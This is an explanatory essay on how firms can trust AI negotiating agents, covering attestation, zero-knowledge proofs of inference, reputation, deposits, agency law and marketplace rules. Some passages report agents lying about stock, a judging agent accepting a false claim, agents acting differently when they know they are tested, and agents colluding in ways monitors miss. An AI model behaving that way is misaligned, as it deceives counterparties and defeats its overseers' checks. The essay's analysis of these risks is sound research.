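Intel and AMD replied that their protections were never meant to stop attackers with physical access. That limit is reasonable for a bank renting computers in a large cloud company's data centre, where the likely attackers are other customers or intruders on the network. It is much more worrying in a marketplace, where a supplier may own the machine that produces the evidence of its honesty. The supplier can open the case without arousing suspicion, and it profits if the buyer believes a false measurement. The equipment would cost very little compared with the $50,000 order a supplier might hope to cheat on.

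A buyer can respond by accepting attestations only from machines in the data centre of a cloud company that has no stake in the deal. The buyer then relies on that company's physical security and staff. It also needs evidence that the machine is in that data centre, because an ordinary attestation does not show where the processor is, and someone who steals a key can use it anywhere. Attestation therefore remains useful between firms that can agree on a neutral host, but it is weak evidence from a supplier that runs its own servers.

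### Which model produced the answer

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets a buyer check which model produced an answer without relying on hardware. A language model computes its answer through a very large number of additions and multiplications, along with some more complicated functions. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Each time it runs the model, it also generates a proof that these calculations, carried out with the committed weights, lead from the buyer's input to the answer. The buyer can check the proof in seconds without seeing the weights. If the provider secretly uses a cheaper model, it cannot generate a valid proof.

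The obstacle is time, because proving a calculation takes far more work than doing it. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang of the University of Waterloo published zkLLM, which proved a run of a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025 another system, zkGPT, needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. Newer systems are probably faster, but still far too slow for negotiations. At 15 minutes per proof, a ten-message negotiation would take two and a half hours if each side waited for the proof before replying. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 300 billion weights would need almost six hours per message.

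Firms could save time by proving only what matters most. A buyer could negotiate at normal speed and withhold payment until the supplier proves that the promised model reviewed the contract. Firms could also skip the proof for the language model and prove only that a short pricing program ran correctly. If the program just multiplies an estimate by 0.85, for example, the proof takes very little time. For routine checks, the statistical tests described earlier need far less computation, but they can only support a suspicion.

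A supplier can also evade a carelessly designed proof. If the proof leaves out the supplier's hidden instructions, the promised model may be following instructions to deceive, so the supplier must commit to its prompt as well. Language models also choose among likely words partly at random, so a supplier could have the promised model write 20 replies, send the most misleading one, and truthfully prove that the model wrote it. The firms can prevent this by fixing the random numbers in advance, for example by combining one secret number from each side.

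### Rooms that only the result can leave

Attestation also lets two agents negotiate inside the same protected hardware. Both firms first check the measurement of the program that runs the negotiation. Each then sends in its agent and its negotiating limit, both encrypted. The agents can exchange whatever they need to, but the program releases only the agreed terms or a message that there is no deal, then erases everything else. For instance, the supplier could let the buyer's agent inspect its stock records without the buyer's staff seeing them.

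*NDAI Agreements*, a 2025 paper by Matthew Stephenson, Andrew Miller and colleagues, models the sale of an invention in such a room. An investor won't pay for an idea before hearing it, but once the inventor has explained it, the investor can use it without paying. If both delegate to agents in protected hardware, the inventor's agent can explain everything, because the investor learns the idea only if its agent pays. Even when agents make mistakes, a budget cap and a minimum acceptable price preserve most of the benefit in the model.

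A room of this kind could run the mediator that Erdogan and colleagues tested, and prove to both firms that it kept their limits secret and followed the announced rule. It can't prove that the firms stated their true limits, so both still gain by misstating them. If both are honest and the room sets the price halfway between the two limits, each firm can calculate the other's limit from the price. For example, if the buyer's limit is 100 and the price is 85, the supplier's limit must be 2 × 85 − 100 = 70.

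A different rule would fix both problems but prevent some worthwhile trades. The room could draw a price at random between 50 and 150 and announce a deal only if both limits allow it. Neither firm can influence the price, so neither gains by misstating its limit, and the price reveals much less. With limits of 70 and 100, however, the firms would trade only 30% of the time. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem also applies inside the room, because the hardware can keep the limits secret but cannot verify that the firms state them truthfully.

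Practical problems remain too. A rented model would have to run inside the room, because otherwise the agents' messages would go to the developer's servers. The room must also restrict how often a firm can enter, or a supplier could return repeatedly with different invented limits and work out the buyer's limit from which ones led to a deal. The owner of the building that houses the hardware could also have physical access to it.

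The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Scaling Trust programme, which Alex Obadia directs. Kairos.fm's *Unbrokered Agent Coordination w/ Alex Obadia* (2026) presents the programme's aims, which are to find ways for agents to negotiate, share information and coordinate securely when their interests differ, and to identify the research and infrastructure this would need. The programme is still a research agenda, so firms cannot yet rely on it for a purchase.

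### Proving the wrong thing

Firms can produce a valid proof and still fail to trade. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, analyses a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that each estimate what a product is worth to the buyer. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share η of the value as the seller's agent estimates it, *m*<sub>S</sub>, so it asks for (1 − η)*m*<sub>S</sub>. The buyer's agent requires a share σ of the value as it estimates it, *m*<sub>B</sub>, so it pays at most (1 − σ)*m*<sub>B</sub>. They can trade only if

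(1 − η)*m*<sub>S</sub> ≤ (1 − σ)*m*<sub>B</sub>.

Suppose both firms in the example order think it fair for the buyer to keep 15% of the value. If both agents estimate the value at 100, the supplier asks for 85, the buyer pays up to 85, and they trade. If the supplier's agent instead estimates the value at 110, it asks for 93.5 and the buyer's agent refuses, even though the firms agree on what is fair and the order costs only 70 to fill.

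The supplier might prove that it followed its pricing rule, which Xie calls execution attestation. This shows that 93.5 is 85% of its agent's estimate, but the buyer never disputed that, and the buyer's agent still won't pay more than 85. The supplier could instead prove which information its agent received. Xie calls this signal attestation. If sales data show that similar firms get unusually good use from the product, the buyer's agent may raise its own estimate. That estimate must reach 110 before the buyer's agent will accept 93.5. An increase to 105 would raise its maximum only to 89.25.

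In other cases, the buyer needs proof that the supplier's agent followed its promised rule, and proof of the supplier's information doesn't help. Suppose both agents estimate the value at 100 and the supplier asks for 85, but the buyer suspects that the supplier's agent ignored its rule and guessed the buyer's limit. In Xie's model, the buyer counts an offer made outside the promised rule as a loss in itself. At 85, the buyer's agent is only just willing to buy, so even a slight suspicion leads it to refuse.

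| Why the buyer's agent refuses | Supplier's price | Buyer's maximum | Does proof of the supplier's information help? | Does proof of its rule help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's estimate is higher (110 against 100) | 93.5 | 85 | Yes, if the buyer raises its estimate enough | No |
| The buyer suspects that the supplier broke its rule | 85 | 85, less if it is suspicious | No | Yes |
| The supplier's rule leaves the buyer only 5% | 95 | 85 | No | No |

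No proof can remove the third conflict, because the firms want to divide the value differently. Removing it requires one of them to change its policy.

Proof may also change the policies firms give their agents. In Xie's example, the seller chooses between flexible pricing and a restrained rule, and the buyer demands either 5% or 25% of the value. Without attestation, the seller prices flexibly and the buyer protects itself by demanding 25%. With attestation, the seller adopts the restrained rule, so the buyer can give its own agent more freedom and demand only 5%. The seller's payoff rises by 29%, from 0.854 to 1.099, before the cost of the attestation.

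This example shows that such an outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. Xie's model sets the cost of the buyer's strict policy at 0.223. The reported payoffs imply that attestation changes the buyer's policy only if this cost is between about 0.220 and 0.228. Below that range the buyer would be strict with or without attestation, and above it the buyer would be lenient either way. Xie also assumes that attestation raises the credible share of the seller's restraint from 20% to 100%, which no hardware now on sale could guarantee after the attacks of 2025.

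Sellers may also supply too little proof or too much. Suppose a proof of the rule costs a seller 3, brings it 2 in extra sales and saves the buyer 5 in inspections. The seller won't pay for it, although the two firms together would be better off by 4. The buyer could solve this by contributing to the cost. Now suppose a proof of the seller's information costs 4 and raises what the buyer will pay from 85 to 93.5. The seller gains 4.5, so it has an incentive to supply the proof, but the buyer loses 8.5 and the two firms together lose 4. Xie concludes that more verification is not always better, because the effect depends on which proposition the seller proves.

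### Fairness, inputs and intentions

Even if the supplier proves which model and prompt its agent uses, the buyer still has to predict what that agent will do. An agent verifiably instructed to deal fairly may interpret fairness in its own way. Verification makes testing more useful, because the buyer can be confident that it is dealing with the agent it tested. But the agent may still be able to tell tests from real orders and behave differently in them. Even if it behaves the same in both, the results are limited evidence of what it will do in situations the tests didn't cover.

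Proof that software ran correctly does not show that its inputs were true. In one of the Salesforce scenarios described earlier, a merchant's agent reported that only two tents were available when the warehouse held 40. The merchant could run an honest agent in attested hardware and give it a stock database that lists only two tents. The agent would report the false figure with a valid signature. To catch this, the buyer needs a signed statement from someone who has seen the warehouse and has no reason to lie.

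Proof of who an agent acts for and what it ran does not show what its principal intends. AP2 matches goods by product codes, and the supplier assigns those codes. A supplier with a genuine identity, a signed checkout and an attested agent can accept payment for 100 good tents and send 100 poor ones under the same code. The buyer then has signed proof of what the supplier promised and, if the identity check was sound, knows which company to pursue. Whether this deters the supplier depends on how much it can lose.

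## Reputation, deposits, liability and market rules

A supplier that sends poor tents can lose future orders, forfeit a deposit or lose a lawsuit, and the marketplace operator can expel it. These threats deter the supplier if it expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain, even if the buyer can't see inside the supplier's agent.

### When future orders keep a supplier honest

In a single deal with the payoffs used so far, each firm does better by cheating. Suppose a buyer and a supplier expect to trade repeatedly, and each deals honestly until the other cheats, after which both always cheat. Let δ be the weight a firm gives its next deal relative to the current one. If the firm values later profits as much as present ones, δ is the chance that there will be another deal.

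- By staying honest, the supplier earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which is 3/(1 − δ).
- By cheating now, it earns 5 and then 1 in every later deal, which is 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. Honest dealing can therefore last if every deal has at least an even chance of leading to another. Even then, two firms that expect each other to cheat will keep cheating. If both know which deal will be the last, neither has a reason to be honest in it. That removes the reason to be honest in the deal before it, and so on back to the first.

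The calculation also assumes that the buyer always notices cheating. If the buyer notices with probability *p*, δ must be at least 1/(1 + *p*). If the buyer notices a quarter of the time, δ must be at least 0.8, so the supplier must expect at least four more deals on average instead of one.

Few buyers in a large marketplace will place four more orders with the same supplier. A reputation system makes up for this by showing each supplier's record to every buyer, so a supplier that cheats one buyer loses orders from others. Reid and colleagues recommend such systems but warn that these depend on persistent identity, because an agent could otherwise cheat and come back under a new name.

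### Names that cost nothing to replace

If buyers trust newcomers and new names are free, a supplier can cheat, register again and cheat the next buyer, earning 5 every time instead of 3. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that much cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established traders. Suppose a newcomer must deal honestly in its first order while the other side takes advantage of it, so it earns 0. An established supplier that cheats gains an extra 2 now but, under its new name, earns 0 instead of 3 on its next order, so cheating is no longer profitable if δ is at least 2/3.

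Honest newcomers face the same initial distrust as returning cheats, because buyers can't tell them apart. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large market where traders occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement achieves much more cooperation than this one. A registration fee of 3 would deter cheats equally well and let buyers trust newcomers from the first order. But the fee would take the whole profit of a small firm that expected only one order, so the firm would stay away.

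Later work supports the idea that new identities must cost something. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* finds that tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying a partner's last move, is stable against traders who keep changing their names only if a new name costs enough. Kenju Kamei, an economist at Durham University, let people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma hide their identities from their partners. When hiding was free, enough people hid to make cooperation fail. When it cost something, almost everyone revealed their identity and cooperated.

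Agent identities are currently very easy to create. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, according to Reid and colleagues. One firm can therefore register many agents and have them praise each other, which is known as a Sybil attack. *AgentValve* (2026) describes this risk in ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public agent registries that has run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. Feedback in these registries rarely comes with evidence that the two agents ever dealt with each other, and scores are very easy to manipulate.

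*AgentValve* also points out that a high score doesn't limit what a buyer can lose. It proposes capping payments at the amount of credit honest agents have extended to the recipient and its associates. Suppose a fraudster's 1,000 identities vouch for each other without limit, but honest firms have extended them only a total of 200 in credit. The fraudster can then take at most 200, however many more identities it creates.

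An operator could instead give each trader one identity that it can't replace. Friedman and Resnick describe a cryptographic method that lets an issuer do this without learning which name belongs to whom. When the traders are firms, the issuer must also decide what counts as one trader, because the owner of a disgraced company can register a new one. Reid and colleagues would tie each agent to a verified principal, so that a reputation system could ignore endorsements that all come from the same principal.

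### A trusted name with a different agent behind it

A good record gives buyers evidence of how an agent behaves and gives the supplier a reputation to lose. If the supplier replaces the model but keeps its own name, it still has that reputation to lose, but the record describes how the old model behaved.

Suppose a provider's agent has completed 500 jobs with a success rate of 92%. The provider then switches to a cheaper model that succeeds 55% of the time. After 20 more jobs, the agent's lifetime score is still almost 91%. The marketplace operator can reveal the drop sooner by publishing recent scores separately. It could also erase the record whenever a firm changes its model, but honest firms would then put off useful updates.

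A firm may also build up its record to cheat once on a large deal. Suppose cheating on an order *s* times the usual size gains the supplier 2*s*. The supplier then earns 1 instead of 3 on every later order of the usual size, so it loses 2δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating is therefore profitable only if *s* exceeds δ/(1 − δ), which is also the expected number of further orders. A supplier that expects nine more ordinary orders gains nothing by cheating on one up to nine times the usual size. But a $50,000 order after a series of $100 orders is 500 times the usual size, so the supplier would gain by cheating unless it expected at least 500 more ordinary orders.

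The temptation is greater if the supplier can start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses the case of a trader that builds up a valuable reputation but can abandon its identity after misconduct. A buyer can reduce the risk by splitting the $50,000 order into instalments and inspecting each one before paying for it. For work the buyer can't inspect, such as a contract review, it needs some other security.

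### Deposits and escrow

A supplier with no reputation to lose can put a deposit at risk instead. If cheating gains the supplier 2 and the buyer catches it a quarter of the time, the supplier's expected loss from cheating is a quarter of the deposit, so the deposit must be at least 8 to deter it.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Smallest deposit that deters it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 25% | 8 |
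| 5% | 40 |
| 1% | 200 |

Deposits work well against short deliveries because buyers nearly always notice them, but badly against careless work because buyers rarely detect it. They also favour large firms. A supplier with 1,000 open orders and a deposit of 8 on each has 8,000 tied up, which an established company can borrow more easily than a new one.

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment as part of the security and releases it once the goods have arrived as promised. In the example order, the supplier spends 70 on good tents and sells them for 85. Suppose it can instead send poor ones that cost it 40, and loses both the tents and the payment if the buyer catches it. With a 25% chance of being caught, it expects to earn 0.75 × 85 − 40 = 23.75 by cheating, compared with 15 by being honest. If it also had to forfeit a deposit of 35 when caught, it would expect to earn 15 by cheating,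 no more than it would by being honest.

Someone still has to judge whether the supplier cheated, and the judge's mistakes make deposits more expensive. Suppose the judge takes a cheat's deposit 25% of the time and an honest supplier's 5% of the time. Cheating then raises the risk of losing the deposit by only 20 percentage points, so the deposit must be at least 10 to deter cheating, and an honest supplier loses 0.5 per order on average. If the judge wrongly punishes honest suppliers 15% of the time, the minimum deposit rises to 20 and an honest supplier loses an average of 3 per order, which is everything it earns.

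Neither trader can be the judge of a dispute, because a buyer that receives the forfeited deposit gains by complaining about good tents, and a supplier gains by denying that bad ones are bad. A smart contract has no stake in the result, but it can't inspect the tents. The firms could appoint an independent inspector, but the fee may exceed the profit on a small order. They could also require the buyer to post a deposit, which it loses if the inspector rejects its complaint. Replacing the inspector with an AI agent may save money but lead to more mistakes. In the Salesforce study, a platform's agent judging a disputed delivery accepted the seller's false statement about a postcode.

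### When an agent's agreement binds its principal

The law already has rules for contracts made by software. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, two firms' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed the terms. The United Nations' 2024 model law on automated contracting, which countries can use as a template, attributes a system's actions to whoever uses the system to take them, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

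Courts have also rejected attempts to blame the software. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in August 2026 when it treated Perplexity's shopping agent as its user's tool, although that case concerned hacking law rather than contracts.

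A firm will therefore usually have to honour its agent's bad bargains. The main exception is a mistake the other side knew about. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led some customers' accounts to trade with B2C2's software at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and intended when he wrote the software, and found he had not been trying to exploit such a mistake. The contracts therefore stood, and the exchange had broken its own terms by reversing the trades.

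This reasoning is harder to apply to a language-model agent. B2C2's program followed fixed rules, so its programmer's intentions explained what it did. Suppose a buyer's agent misplaces a decimal point and offers 850 for the order worth 100. The supplier's agent notes in its reasoning that this must be an error and accepts. Nobody at the supplier knows about the error, and the person who wrote the agent's instructions never considered such a case. A court would have to decide whether the agent's reasoning counts as the supplier's knowledge. An optional rule in the UN model law would help the buyer. It bars a firm from relying on an action by the other side's agent that the other side could not reasonably have expected, if the firm knew or should have known this.

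When a principal lowers its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 but leaves the old mandate in circulation, a seller that accepts a $15,000 offer in good faith has a strong case for holding the principal to the deal. The law on human representatives generally binds principals to the authority they appear to have given. The principal could then try to recover the loss from the company that runs the agent or the one that trained its model, but those companies' contracts usually cap what they owe. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software but not a business's purely financial losses.

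Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, starts from problems recognised in the law of human representatives and looks for solutions in software rather than legal penalties. Much software separates the client that sends a request from the server that decides whether to carry it out. Riedl argues that this separation can restrain an AI agent, arguably more strongly than the law restrains a human one. For example, a bank's server can refuse a payment above $10,000 even if the agent has agreed to it.

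Liability deters cheating best on large orders, because a buyer may sue over a loss of $20,000 but will not sue over $20. Reputation protects frequent small orders but fails on a single large one. A lawsuit is useful only if the buyer can find the supplier and the supplier has money. A buyer cannot be sure of either with a company registered last week, so it should also ask for a deposit.

### What the marketplace operator can require

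Traders rarely negotiate judges, evidence and deposits for each order, so the marketplace operator often sets these terms for everyone. Reid and colleagues suggest that the operator begin with standards of conduct. A precise rule might forbid false statements about stock and invented rival offers but let an agent decline to state its negotiating limit. Firms could write their agents' instructions to match such a rule, and an arbitrator could apply it, whereas a general promise of fair dealing would leave too much to each agent's interpretation.

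The arbitrator also needs evidence. Reid and colleagues propose a shared log in which each firm signs a record of what its own agent did. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link and reveals the tampering. If 80 tents arrive instead of 100, the log will contain the buyer's signed order for 100 and whatever the supplier signed when it packed them. The supplier's signature doesn't prove how many it packed, but the supplier can't later deny what it signed. If the traders keep copies of the latest hash, the operator can't secretly rewrite the log.

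Some disputes arise because two agents understand a word differently. Before a deal becomes binding, the operator can require both agents to send a structured statement of its terms. If one agent lists the deadline as the day the tents leave the warehouse and the other as the day they arrive, the software can stop the deal.

Mandatory joint testing would let the operator find failures that no firm can find alone. The operator provides a test environment, every firm enters its agent, and all of them see the results. But an agent that recognises the test may behave better than it does in the market. Reid and colleagues describe a check for this. Testers tell the agent in some trials that someone is evaluating it and in others that nobody is monitoring it, and keep everything else the same. If the agent lies only when told that nobody is watching, its good test results are weak evidence of how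 it behaves in the market. An agent that believes neither statement could still pass this check.

If market-wide monitoring shows several sellers raising prices together, the operator can suspend their agents automatically, although similar prices alone don't prove collusion. Sellers profit from collusion, so they have little reason to look for it in their own agents. Reid and colleagues therefore want marketplaces to require firms to check their agents' messages and reasoning. They warn against training agents to pass these checks, because the agents could learn to collude in ways the checks don't detect.

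A cancellation period gives principals time to catch mistakes that agents make in seconds. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends a way to undo transactions, along with spending caps, receipts and a fresh confirmation before anything unusual. These controls still work when an agent uses its customer's browser and the company can't tell it is dealing with software.

Free cancellation raises suppliers' costs, though. A buyer's agent could accept an offer of 85, keep looking, and cancel if it finds one at 83. If a fifth of buyers cancel and each cancellation costs the supplier 5 in reserved stock, the supplier must recover 1.25 more from every completed order. The operator could charge a small cancellation fee to discourage this. It must also include the right to cancel in its rules in advance, since the exchange in *Quoine* lost because its terms made completed trades irreversible.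 After a cancellation, the supplier still knows any price limit that the buyer's agent revealed.

### Mediating the choice of agents

All of these rules apply to agents that firms have already chosen. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, by Omer Madmon and Moshe Tennenholtz (May 2026), proposes that a mediator also influence which agents firms deploy. In its first example, two firms' agents bargain over a contract. Each firm chooses a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. Firm 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which makes bargaining more efficient but shifts it in firm 2's favour. The table gives firm 1's payoff first.

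| Firm 2's choice | Firm 1 chooses the strong model | Firm 1 chooses the cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap model | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Strong model with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap model with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Firm 1 always does better with the cheap model, and firm 2 always does better with the cheap model and the tool. Each therefore gets 3.90, for a total of 7.80, although both would get more with strong models and no tool. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but the total rises to 8.47. Firm 1 gains 0.72 and firm 2 loses 0.05, so firm 2 would oppose the ban unless firm 1 or the platform compensated it.

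A platform acting as mediator can sometimes change firms' choices by promising a payment it never has to make. Suppose two firms must choose between free conversation and a structured message format. If both choose conversation, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The platform promises a bonus of 8 to any firm that chooses conversation when the other doesn't. Conversation is then the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both choose it and the platform pays nothing.

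Madmon and Tennenholtz also took the average payoffs of 13 real language models in a large set of simulated negotiations and treated the firms' choice of model as a game. When the platform allowed only Gemini models, except one outdated version, the total payoff in equilibrium rose by about 11%. If the platform also allowed the outdated version, the firms could settle on a result worse than with no restriction, so a small error in the rules could do harm. The total rose more, by about 30%, when the platform recommended a pair of models and gave the firms discount vouchers only if both followed the recommendation. The gain was about 20% after subtracting the full cost of the vouchers. All the models are long out of date, so these figures illustrate the method but are weak evidence about today's agents.

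The same approach could in principle correct the choice between fair and exploitative agents. An exploitative agent earns at most 2 more per deal than a fair one, so a penalty of 2 per deal would remove its advantage if the operator could always recognise exploitation. If the operator recognises it in only a quarter of deals, the penalty has to be 8, the same as the deposit calculated earlier. Model lists and vouchers avoid this problem only where the platform hosts the models itself, and even then a firm can write exploitative instructions for an approved model.

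Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that some markets correct themselves and that a mediator can make things worse. They call for research into when mediation is needed, and suggest that a mediator could be required to leave no firm worse off. The ban on the tool would not meet that requirement.

### Norms from the developer of both agents

A model developer can influence firms' agents before any marketplace does, as with Anthropic's work on negotiation norms. 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times's unnamed sources, reports that the company has considered asking users to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) compares the document to a power of attorney. Anthropic declined to comment.

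If one developer supplies both agents, it can solve the prisoner's dilemma by training both to be honest, and each firm gets 3. This lasts only while both firms keep using its models, and a firm that loses business by being honest can switch to a developer with looser norms. Anthropic's book-trading experiment suggests the loss may be small. Agents traded for 201 employees, half with instructions to be ruthless and half with instructions to help everyone get a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, a sixth of the gain from upgrading Anthropic's cheapest model to Opus. In Vaccaro's much larger competition, warm agents consistently did better than ruthless ones. Neither result shows what happens when an agent lies about its goods, which can be much more profitable than a harsh tone.

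A shared developer also has a conflict of interest whenever a buyer and a supplier rent the same model, because it then represents both sides of a negotiation, which a lawyer generally can't do. The developer may earn far more from one of them, and neither can check whether the model favours the larger customer. The content of the norms also matters, because a norm against lying helps buyers, while a norm against aggressive price cuts would help rival sellers keep prices high.

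Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with stockbrokers, who in the United States must pass exams and seek the best available price for their clients. They suggest that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether the agent has understood its client. If an independent body ran the exams, firms would not have to rely on the developer's claims about how its model negotiates.

### Who checks the operator?

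Most of these rules give more power to the marketplace operator, whose own incentives may diverge from the traders'. If an operator takes a 10% commission, it earns 9.5 when colluding suppliers charge 95, but only 7.1 when competition brings the price down to 71. It may therefore be slow to act when its monitoring detects collusion. It may also lose its commission if it settles a dispute with a refund. The operator can read both sides' messages, and it may sell competing goods. Traders can't see how it ranks offers or why it suspends an agent.

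A marketplace operator can also use safety rules to exclude rivals. Amazon gave security reasons for blocking Muse, but it also wants shoppers to see its own pages. In *The Right to be Represented by an Agent*, the investor Albert Wenger (2026) argues that people need a right to act through an agent. Such a right would limit an operator's power to exclude agents, though the operator would still need a way to keep out fraudulent ones.

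Traders can leave a biased marketplace, which constrains small operators, but a supplier that gets most of its orders through one marketplace can't easily leave. One operator is also easier to watch than thousands of agents. An auditor can compare its decisions with its published rules, and traders can keep copies of its log. The law can also target operators specifically, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does by forbidding the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings or using other sellers' private data to compete with them.

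*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) proposes dividing the operator's powers among several institutions, as established markets do. A marketplace could run the trading system while an independent arbitrator judges disputes, an outside company holds the deposits and a regulator receives the monitoring data. The operator would then gain nothing when a deposit was wrongly forfeited, and it couldn't hide evidence of collusion to protect its commission. Traders would have to pay for these institutions through fees.

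This division is unlikely to arise on its own. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that an economy of AI agents is on course to emerge without deliberate design and with few barriers between it and the human economy. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. If a Muse user's agent and a seller's agent on another platform disagree about a refund, each platform can discipline its own agent, but neither can make the other accept its decision.
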